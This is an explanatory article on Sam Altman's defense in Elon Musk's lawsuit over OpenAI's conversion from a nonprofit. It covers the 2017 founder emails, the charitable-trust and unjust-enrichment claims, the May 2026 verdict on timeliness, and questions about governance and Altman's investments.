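# Sam Altman's defense of OpenAI's restructuring in Musk v. OpenAI

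## The lawsuit and what Altman had to answer

*Musk v. Altman* was a lawsuit over whether the leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, unlawfully turned a charity into a business for their own gain. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was one of its largest early donors, sued chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself in 2024, and later added Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, as a defendant. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. On May 18 a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims the same day. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits, so Altman won without a decision on most of what he had argued. Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit,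 the federal appeals court for the region, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

### OpenAI from charity to company

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Under its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI's purpose was to fund AI research and development, and it was to seek to "open source" its technology (release it for anyone to use and modify) "when applicable". The certificate also stated that the corporation was not "organized for the private gain of any person". The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI (2025), in the motion for summary judgment it filed with Altman and Brockman, counted only about $133.2 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020.

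Musk gave between a quarter and a third of that, depending on the figure used. The figure at trial was $38 million. Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, took it from the evidence and itemized part of it: $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017, and $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Less than a year earlier, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she had treated a figure of more than $44 million as undisputed. Musk's lawyer had said about $45 million, and OpenAI's "less than $45M" fits both of the judge's figures. She never reconciled them. The lower figure is probably better because it dates from after the two sides had exchanged evidence, but The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* still gave $44 million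 after the verdict.

In 2017 the founders decided that donations would not cover the cost of building advanced AI, and fell out over what to do. Musk left the board in February 2018. He kept paying toward the rent until September 2020, just under $10 million in all.

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a capped-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn returns only up to a limit. OpenAI moved all of its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property from the nonprofit to the subsidiary. A witness testifying for OpenAI put the limit "north of $250 billion", and only returns above that would reach the nonprofit.

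Microsoft invested $1 billion in the subsidiary in July 2019, in exchange for up to $20 billion of its profits. Microsoft added $2 billion in March 2021, with its return capped at $12 billion. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, it agreed to invest another $10 billion. The cap on that investment was $60 billion, rising by 20 percent a year from 2025. Musk later singled out the 2023 deal as the one that betrayed the charity. Another investment of $750 million followed in late 2024.

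The October 2025 restructuring replaced this arrangement with OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Microsoft holds 27 percent of it and other investors and employees hold 47 percent, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds the remaining 26 percent and controls the company, at least formally.

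### Two suits and a refused injunction

Musk first sued in a California state court on February 29, 2024. He withdrew that suit on June 11, the day before a hearing on whether its claims were legally sufficient. He sued again in federal court on August 5. In November he expanded the complaint to 26 claims, including fraud, antitrust violations and racketeering. He also added Microsoft as a defendant and his own AI company, xAI, as a plaintiff.

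Musk also asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit while the case went on. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that he is likely to win. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied the request on March 4, 2025. She called Musk's chances of showing that his donations had created a charitable trust "a toss-up". She found the emails in which Altman and Brockman endorsed the nonprofit "highly suggestive", but there was no contract and no document setting terms for the gifts. At a hearing the month before, she had said that it was "just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake" (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*).

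The ruling was only a partial victory for Altman. Gonzalez Rogers also wrote that if a trust existed, the public would have an interest in preventing its breach, and that using tax-subsidized donations to fund a conversion to a for-profit would cause irreparable harm. She offered an early trial on that claim in the fall of 2025, but the trial did not take place until the following spring.

In May 2025 the judge dismissed some of Musk's claims as legally inadequate. Five of his core claims against Altman and OpenAI went forward: breach of an implied contract, unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust. She left the antitrust claims for a later phase, which also came to include OpenAI's counterclaims. That October she made Musk choose between the implied contract and unjust enrichment claims. He kept unjust enrichment, so he was no longer asking the court to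 enforce a contract with Altman.

### What Musk had to prove

A charitable trust is property given for a stated charitable purpose, and its holders must use it for that purpose. To prove a breach, Musk had to show that he intended to create such a trust, that it held property, that it had a charitable purpose, and that the defendants departed from that purpose. The purpose was the difficult element because most gifts to charities simply support the organization and create no trust. According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease can create a trust, but an unrestricted gift to the hospital generally cannot. Musk said he gave his money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and stay open source. OpenAI said he had given general support.

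Unjust enrichment requires that the defendant received a benefit and unjustly kept it at someone else's expense. Musk relied on a version called quasi-contract, in which a court treats the parties as if they had made an agreement because fairness demands it. He argued that he and the defendants had an understanding about what OpenAI would be, and that the defendants abandoned that understanding but kept the benefit of his money. OpenAI objected that he had never expected to be paid for his help. Gonzalez Rogers held that he did not need to have expected payment, since he was not claiming wages for services.

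To prove fraud, a plaintiff must show a false statement or concealment, knowledge that it was false, intent to make him rely on it, justified reliance, and resulting damage. A promise can count as a false statement if the person making it had no intention of keeping it, and Musk made this claim about the assurances he received in 2017 and early 2018. The companion claim, constructive fraud, requires a relationship of trust, an act or concealment that breaches the duty arising from it, reliance, and damage, but not proof of a deliberate lie.

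### The claims that reached the jury

In October 2025 OpenAI, Altman and Brockman asked Gonzalez Rogers to decide the remaining claims in their favor without a trial. Much of their argument against the trust claim concerned how Musk's money had reached the nonprofit. He had given first to YC.org, a charity that received donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money and keeps only the right to advise where it should go. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore lost any legal interest in the money before the nonprofit received it, and could not sue over what happened to it next. It also argued that California law does not let a donor enforce a charitable trust merely because he donated.

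Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments on January 15, 2026. She reasoned that Musk had used his right to advise, that the funds had passed the money to OpenAI as he asked, and that barring him from court for using an intermediary would leave many charitable gifts with no one to enforce them. She also read the California cases as allowing donors to sue. She left for trial the disputed factual questions of whether Musk had attached his two conditions and whether he had sued in time.

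At that stage, Gonzalez Rogers had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to Musk, who opposed the motion, and decide only whether there was a real dispute for a trial to resolve. Her ruling was therefore not a finding that Musk was probably right. She rejected several of Altman's legal arguments, including the ones about who may sue, but he could still argue at trial that Musk's gifts had come without conditions and that the suit was too late.

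The fraud claims also survived it, and then Musk dropped them himself. On April 24, 2026, three days before jury selection, Gonzalez Rogers granted his request to "streamline" the case, according to Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026) confirms that both fraud and constructive fraud went. Streamlining was the stated reason, and whether there was a tactical one behind it is a matter of guesswork. The effect is clearer. Musk no longer had to prove that Altman had knowingly deceived him, or that he had been justified in believing what Altman told him. (His lawyers attacked Altman's honesty at trial all the same.)

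Two claims against Altman remained: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the verdict form listed the first claim against Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation, and the second against those three and OpenAI Group PBC. A separate claim accused Microsoft alone of aiding and abetting the breach of trust.

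The trial opened with jury selection on April 27, and the jurors heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, including all four founders. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers would make the binding decision. Federal judges can use advisory juries for claims that carry no right to a jury trial, such as a request to enforce a trust. Gonzalez Rogers had said beforehand that she would probably follow the verdict, and when it came she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

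### What Musk asked for

The jury considered only liability. If Musk had won, Gonzalez Rogers would have decided the remedies without the jury, in a second stage that never took place.

Mekelburg and Burnson put Musk's demand at up to $134 billion just before the trial, and Goldman put it at $150 billion after the verdict without explaining the difference. Musk had asked that any award go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him. He also wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure, making OpenAI a nonprofit research organization again, and to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions. About two weeks before the trial, OpenAI called these demands a "legal ambush".

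### Altman's answer

Altman's defense had four parts. He and OpenAI denied that anyone had promised Musk that OpenAI would always be purely a nonprofit, or had accepted his money on that condition. Altman testified that Musk had himself suggested creating a for-profit and wanted to control it, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). He told the jury that the investments and changes of structure had served the charity by making it one of the largest nonprofits in the world. OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued years too late and was a competitor trying to slow the company down.

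## Whether Altman broke a promise to Musk

Altman argued that nobody had promised Musk that OpenAI would stay purely a nonprofit. In his account, Musk agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit, and the talks about creating one failed because Musk demanded control of it. Altman concluded that creating one later, without Musk, broke no commitment. He testified before the jury on May 12, 2026, that neither he nor the other founders had promised Musk not to pursue a for-profit subsidiary, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

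Most of the evidence is in emails, texts and notes that the founders wrote between 2015 and 2018. OpenAI published its own selections from them, first in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (March 2024), which lists Altman, Brockman and Sutskever among its authors, and then in a longer timeline, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (December 2024). On January 16, 2026, the day after Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial, OpenAI published *The truth Elon left out* in response to quotations in one of Musk's court filings.

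### Whether Musk wanted a for-profit

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit before it existed. In November 2015 Altman sent him a plan for one, and Musk replied that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders). He went along with the nonprofit anyway. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million for it, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion and wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." In the March 2024 post, Altman and his co-authors compared that pledge with the less than $45 million Musk gave. The shortfall helps explain why the nonprofit ran out of money, but it is not evidence about what anyone had promised him.

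Musk said he donated on the condition that OpenAI stay open source. In an exchange included in the same post, Sutskever told him that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". A one-word reply is thin evidence, but OpenAI's certificate of incorporation had also promised open source only "when applicable". This looks like the weaker of his two alleged conditions.

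By the summer of 2017 the founders were talking about billions of dollars. On July 13 Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, Musk's employee and liaison to OpenAI, that Musk had said the nonprofit was the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". A week later Brockman emailed Musk a plan for OpenAI to become a for-profit in 2018. Musk replied that he had a "tentative game plan" of his own. On August 11, after OpenAI's software beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, he wrote, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI." On September 15 his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI says Birchall did this on Musk's instructions. The registration is the best evidence for the second step in Altman's defense because it does not depend on anyone's summary of a conversation.

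That September Musk also discussed the plan on a call with Brockman and Sutskever. In their filing, Musk's lawyers quoted notes of the call, apparently Brockman's, to show him insisting that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI printed the rest of the passage, including the description of a for-profit that his lawyers had cut out. Musk had asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and would be a "B-corp or C-corp or something". B-corp was the founders' name for a public benefit corporation.

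OpenAI also overstated its case when it claimed that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". In the notes, Musk said only that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form", and he called it "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground. He also said he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up. So although Musk had suggested a company of some kind in 2015, OpenAI's current form seems to have been Altman's idea.

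The weak point in Altman's argument is that agreeing to one for-profit does not mean agreeing to another. Musk could have accepted a company that he ran and still objected to one that Altman ran, with different investors and different limits on their profits. He made a similar distinction at trial, testifying that he was "not averse to a small for-profit" that funded the nonprofit, "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog", according to The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*. The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reported that he repeated under cross-examination that he was fine with a nonprofit having a capped for-profit arm.

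Musk's answer weakened his claim, though. If he accepted a for-profit arm, his condition cannot have been that OpenAI stay purely a nonprofit. It must have been about the arm's size, purpose or control, and no document set such terms for his gifts. His own 2017 plan is also hard to describe as a small for-profit, since he wanted most of the shares in a company that was supposed to raise billions.

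### The fight over control

On September 4, 2017, Zilis texted Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 percent of the equity. About a week later, Musk emailed Sutskever and Brockman a plan for the board in which he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", "but this will change quickly". He expected a board of 12 to 16 people and estimated his own influence at 25 percent if it had 16. OpenAI's December 2024 timeline quoted the line without the words about change, though it printed the whole email underneath. The March 2024 post, which Altman co-wrote, had listed "initial board control" among Musk's terms and said elsewhere that he wanted "full control".

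Altman acknowledged in his testimony that Musk had said his control would be temporary, but said he did not believe it. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman said Musk was unwilling to sign a contract to that effect. Quartz reported that Altman gave two further reasons, which were that Musk did not trust other people with important decisions and had made it a rule to work only on ventures he controlled.

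Altman also described a "particularly hair-raising moment" in which the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. As Altman recalled it more than eight years later, Musk said something like he hadn't thought about it much, but maybe it should pass to his children. OpenAI had told the same story in January 2026, along with Musk's statement that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, but it cited no note or email from the time as evidence of the remark about the children.

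Better evidence comes from an email that Sutskever and Brockman sent to Musk and Altman on September 20, 2017, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can). They wrote this years before the lawsuit, and said they would give up equity and personal control to keep working with him. They also wrote that they had been ready to ignore the question of who would control AGI "while Sam stood his ground", which supports Altman's testimony that he objected at the time.

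In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also wrote that they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgments, did not understand why the title of CEO mattered so much to him, and wondered whether AGI was really his main motivation. At trial, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, used the email to argue that Altman had been "fixated" on becoming CEO. Musk's demand for control probably did end the talks, as Altman said, but Altman wanted to run the company too.

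Altman's deposition adds little on these talks. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) described the parts that became public in January 2026, and its extracts from Altman's deposition concern personal investments and OpenAI's valuation. At trial, Altman testified that Musk had tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla, Musk's car company. Elizabeth Lopatto, covering the trial for The Verge, reported that Molo accused Altman of lying, because in the deposition he had been "not sure one way or the other". Altman asked to see more of the transcript for context, and Molo refused.

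On the underlying fact Altman was right. In early February 2018 Musk forwarded an email recommending that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and commented that this was "exactly right". (Gonzalez Rogers later attributed the phrase to Musk himself. According to the March 2024 post, it came from the email he forwarded.)

### What Altman told Musk in September 2017

Musk answered "Honest Thoughts" nine minutes later, according to the email timestamps. "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit," he wrote. He would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup. He added that the earlier proposal was off the table. Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI's timeline lists the reply at the same minute as both of Musk's messages, but Gonzalez Rogers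 dated it to the next day, which is more plausible. Zilis also told Musk that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit" and that Brockman wanted to continue with it.

This is the closest Altman came to a written promise. He and his co-authors left it out of the March 2024 post, which went straight from the failed talks to the Tesla proposal. In OpenAI's October 2025 motion, its lawyers called the statements "at best, expressions of present feeling". Taken alone, Altman's sentence does read that way, since a person can be enthusiastic about a structure and change it two years later. But Musk had just asked for a firm commitment and made his funding conditional on it, so he could reasonably have taken the reply as a yes.

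Musk had also told Altman and his co-founders that they were free to leave and start something of their own. In 2019 they instead moved OpenAI's work into the capped-profit subsidiary, which was very close to what Musk had said he would not fund.

OpenAI also argued that Musk could not have relied on the assurance, because he had stopped his significant funding in August 2017, a month before Altman wrote. That date also undercuts part of Altman's testimony. He told the jury that Musk ended the quarterly gifts after failing to get his way, but in August the founders were still negotiating. In their March 2024 post, Altman and his co-authors gave an account that better fits the date in the motion, writing that Musk withheld funding in the middle of the discussions. Musk did keep paying OpenAI's rent for three more years.

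### Brockman's journal

On November 6, 2017, less than seven weeks after Altman's reply, Brockman wrote a long private entry about what to do next. Musk's lawyers obtained it in pretrial discovery and used it to argue that the assurances had been false.

They quoted Brockman's conclusion, after a breakfast with Sutskever, that "we truly want the b-corp". He had also written that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". If they turned OpenAI into a for-profit, he expected Musk's story to "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Musk took this to mean that his co-founders had secretly settled on a for-profit, knew they were telling him something untrue, and let him keep donating.

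OpenAI replied that the "lie" would have been to accept Musk's terms and then create a for-profit anyway, and that Brockman was giving a reason not to do it. By its account, Zilis had told Brockman and Sutskever in early October how Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit. They were to give him two more board seats, agree not to quit for some time, and sign a non-solicit agreement, which normally bars people who leave from recruiting their former colleagues. Brockman and Sutskever never accepted these terms.

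The full entry supports OpenAI on the "lie" sentence. Right after it, Brockman drafted what they could tell Musk, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. Musk's lawyers left this out, along with the last words of the sentence about honesty, "just without him". Musk already knew that his co-founders had wanted a for-profit, but Brockman expected to have hidden from him that they still wanted one and meant to leave him out.

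That is still damaging, and OpenAI's explanation does not fully account for it. Brockman was imagining a conversion to a for-profit, with no mention of Musk's October terms, and he thought Musk would be right to call them dishonest. OpenAI also left out entries that look worse. Gonzalez Rogers quoted one from September 2017 in which Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another, from days after November 6, he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". According to Heath, when Brockman was asked about the first entry at his deposition, he said money was secondary to the mission but "definitely mattered".

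The journal is much stronger evidence about Brockman, who wrote it, than about Altman. By Brockman's account, Altman wanted Musk to stay on the board and did not want to "go to war" with him. Altman also told the other two that if they would be unhappy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp", so by November he was open to a for-profit. That does not show that he was lying in September, and he never proposes to mislead Musk in the passages the two sides published.

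When Brockman and Sutskever met Musk, they told him they wanted to get more results and raise money within the nonprofit. According to the journal, Musk doubted that anyone would donate $10 billion but encouraged them to try. Altman testified that he and Brockman raised about $50 million from donors, far less than they needed. OpenAI says that in mid-January 2018 Musk agreed to raise $10 billion by selling digital tokens, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary, and then turned against the idea.

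On January 31 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". In its timeline, OpenAI introduced this email with a heading claiming that he thought failure was certain unless OpenAI merged into Tesla. But Musk named two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously". He wrote that the first would need "a major increase in funds donated". This helps Musk's case because he was still thinking of OpenAI as something donors would fund.

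Brockman replied that night that they must "try our best to remain a non-profit", and that Altman was working on a new fundraising structure. His assurance was hedged, and he hinted at what might replace the nonprofit.

Musk left the board three weeks later. That December he emailed the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI offers this email as proof that he knew donations would not be enough. It probably is, but he did not specify what kind of organization should raise the money.

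### The judge on the assurances

Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury should consider the assurances. At a hearing on January 7, 2026, she said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure, according to New India Abroad's *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial*. Eight days later, in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she rejected the argument that Altman and Brockman had only expressed feelings, because their statements concerned "the existence and maintenance of the non-profit structure", which could be a matter of fact. She added that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive", but she drew no such inference about Altman.

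Gonzalez Rogers also left it to the jury to decide whether Musk had relied on what he was told. OpenAI cited his deposition, in which he said he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". She answered that his co-founders had repeatedly reassured him and that he had gone on to give millions of dollars more. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told Bloomberg that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances" (*OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). This overstated the ruling, which held only that a jury could see it that way.

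All of this reasoning was about fraud, which Musk dropped before trial. The main claim left was the charitable trust claim, which the September 2017 emails could support only indirectly. By then Musk had already made the quarterly gifts that accounted for most of his $38 million, so he could not have made them on the condition that Altman give an assurance. At most, the assurance was evidence of what everyone had understood earlier.

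For the earlier period, OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts recorded no gifts with restrictions attached, and its lawyers said that Musk had access to them and never objected. They also argued that the only conditions his side could name were the purposes already in OpenAI's public documents. Gonzalez Rogers did not think this defeated the claim, because a donor can give for a specific purpose that the charity already has. The evidence that Musk had done so was largely his own testimony. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document, text message, or legal contract" had appeared. Gonzalez Rogers had said the week before that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

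## Whether the restructuring served the charity, and whether Altman could be believed

Altman's second argument, which did not depend on what anyone had told Musk in 2017, was that bringing in investors had made the nonprofit far richer than it could have become otherwise. He said that advanced AI cost billions of dollars to build and that donors would never have given that much. According to the Daily Journal, he told the jury he had done "the best I could to maximize the value of the nonprofit" at every step. Musk's lawyers replied that the nonprofit had been sidelined and that the jury could not rely on Altman's word.

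### Whether OpenAI needed investors

Microsoft's $13 billion was 260 times the $50 million that Altman and Brockman had raised from donors. Altman testified that Microsoft's money gave OpenAI the computing capacity for its most advanced models and its commercial products. He argued that a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

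Molo objected that Stanford University had raised $3 billion, The Mendocino Voice reported. The comparison is poor because Stanford has generations of graduates to ask, and even $3 billion is less than a quarter of what Microsoft put in. But the $50 million is only what two founders managed to raise, and a nonprofit that tried harder or longer might have raised more. Musk's own December 2018 email saying OpenAI needed billions a year is better evidence for Altman than the fundraising total.

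The need for capital also explains the 2019 structure better than the 2025 one. OpenAI capped its first investors' profits and urged them, in the terms it sent, to think of the investment as a donation. Microsoft invested all of its $13 billion under caps, so that investment is not evidence that the caps had to be removed. Altman testified that OpenAI removed them only after its leaders changed their view of what it needed to stay competitive. That is plausible. In early 2026, a few months after removing the caps, OpenAI raised another $122 billion, according to *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an unofficial list of its shareholders. Nobody knows how much of that investors would have put in with the caps still in place.

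### What the Foundation's stake is worth

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26 percent at about $130 billion, which implies $500 billion for the whole company. It still used the $130 billion figure in January 2026. By the trial, investors valued the company at $852 billion, and 26 percent of that is about $221 billion. OpenAI put the stake at about $200 billion on May 4, according to Quartz (2026), and Altman gave the same figure on the stand eight days later. He said, "I do not believe I could have taken any other actions" to get that much into a nonprofit, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*.

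His number looks about right because it falls between two estimates of the stake's value, though the Foundation's exact percentage at the time is uncertain. The $852 billion valuation included $122 billion of new money, and selling new shares normally reduces existing owners' percentages. If the Foundation's stake shrank in proportion, it was about 22 percent, worth $190 billion. The leaked table lists 25.8 percent and $220 billion, which is surprisingly little dilution for a round that size. One possible reason is that the Foundation receives additional ownership once the company reaches a certain valuation, a term that Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, described in *Built to benefit everyone* when the restructuring closed.

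The increase since October came from investors valuing the company more highly, and it could reverse. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that a coalition of critics, Eyes on OpenAI, wants the Foundation to diversify because its wealth depends heavily on one company. The stake is also hard to spend. When Molo asked why the nonprofit had gone so long without full-time employees, Altman said that its equity was not liquid and that it had been unable to make grants "until very recently". He pointed to the nonprofit's new programs on Alzheimer's disease and on protecting people as AI advances. Molo told the jury that the Foundation had hired staff only a month before the trial, and that it mostly made grants instead of doing AI research.

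Molo's main reply to the $200 billion was an analogy, reported in Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). He said that a man who robs a bank of a million dollars can't defend himself by pointing out that he left $100 million behind. Molo is right that making a charity richer does not excuse using its property for the wrong purpose. But his analogy assumes that the money was already in the bank, when most of OpenAI's value did not exist in 2019 and investors paid for much of what created it.

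He also asked how much the nonprofit might have had without the alleged breach, a harder question for Altman. Under the 2019 terms, the nonprofit would have received everything above the investors' caps, whereas now it gets 26 percent of all returns. If the caps had totaled $250 billion, the old terms would have paid the charity more once total returns passed about $338 billion. The real threshold was higher, because the caps exceeded $250 billion and later investors would have wanted returns too. Even so, at a valuation of $852 billion, the charity may have given up a great deal. Altman's best answer is that OpenAI would not have reached that valuation with caps.

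### Who controls the company

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's case, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had relied on it to recruit people. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

That met the former employees' main objection, but Altman can claim only part of the credit. OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI was still defending itself to Bonta on May 15, when its lawyers told him in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a petition from nonprofits,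 labor leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus and planned changes.

Jennings and Bonta agreed in October not to object to the revised plan, in return for a set of commitments:

- The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
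- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.
- The company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its staff and technology without charge.

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the nonprofit's approval to change the company's mission or sell its main assets, and 21 days' notice to the state before the nonprofit consents to a change of control. It gives a San Francisco court jurisdiction over disputes. These commitments are the best evidence for Altman's claim that the charity is still in charge, because they do not depend on his good intentions.

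But they do not show that he treated the charity properly before 2025. The memorandum states that it does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation. Bonta's office also relied "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI had told it, including that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, though Jennings' office hired its own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the restructuring, called the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the first plan. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

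At trial, Kolter testified that nobody had interfered with his safety work since he joined the board in 2024. This partly answers Weissman, but a committee that works without interference may still never overrule anyone.

Altman is chief executive of both the Foundation and the company, and he sits on the board that would have to dismiss him. Molo asked whether he would ever fire himself. "I have no current plans to do so," Altman said. He also testified that chief executives commonly sit on their companies' boards. That is true, and the other directors could outvote him. But the attorneys general required only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply.

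The nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he was back five days later. According to *Who trusts Sam Altman?* (2026), Taylor testified that the board rehired him because most of the employees intended to leave too, and OpenAI would effectively have ceased to exist. Altman had made it a condition of his return that the old board be replaced by one that "would work with me". Molo showed the jury texts from that weekend in which Altman, Taylor and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed who should be on the new board. Altman replied that he had needed reassurance before coming back, and that the board that fired him had appointed the new members.

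That may be formally correct, but it does not help Altman much. The board used its legal power to fire him, and then most of the directors who had done so lost their seats. The 2025 commitments added legal powers but did not change what happens if the staff side with the chief executive.

### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners

Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, so Musk's lawyers cited his other investments to argue that he had profited. Bloomberg reported Altman's testimony that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million at the start. Brockman put in none of his own money and holds a stake worth almost $30 billion.

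Molo showed the jury a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest was about $1.7 billion in Helion, a startup trying to generate power from nuclear fusion. He also held $633 million in Stripe, a payments company, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-aging drugs.

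Altman answered that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement in 2024, and did not sign it himself. GeekWire reported that when Molo asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That description leaves out his earlier advocacy for working with Helion. He had asked OpenAI's board to explore it in late 2022 and vouched for it as a good deal, while he was chairman of Helion's board.

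Altman's role in a $200 million data deal with Reddit in 2024 is harder to reconcile with recusal. He held a large stake in Reddit at the time and took part in the negotiations for OpenAI. He explained that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board wanted him there because he knew the most about it, and that the board would approve the final terms. Those are sensible precautions, but the arrangement was not the "standard corporate recusal" he called it, because he helped negotiate the deal.

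Some of the sums were less damaging than they sounded. Altman's stake in the chip maker Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million, although OpenAI had a $10 billion computing deal with the company. OpenAI has never bought power from Helion, which has none to sell yet.

However, a private company can gain value from a partnership long before it sells anything. Four days before Altman testified, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him about a report that he had proposed OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Altman owns about a third of Helion, so his stake would have grown to more than $10 billion on paper. The committee took these details from *The Wall Street Journal*, and its letter requested information and made no finding of wrongdoing. Ten Republican state attorneys general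 separately urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public.

The letter also cited a report that the board in 2023 knew little about Altman's investments, which conflicts with his testimony about full disclosure. Minutes or recusal records from the time could settle this, but the Reuters, WIRED and GeekWire accounts of his testimony mentioned none. Helion's spokesperson supported him on recusal, but the statement began "As Sam has shared", so it may only repeat his own account.

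### The cross-examination on honesty

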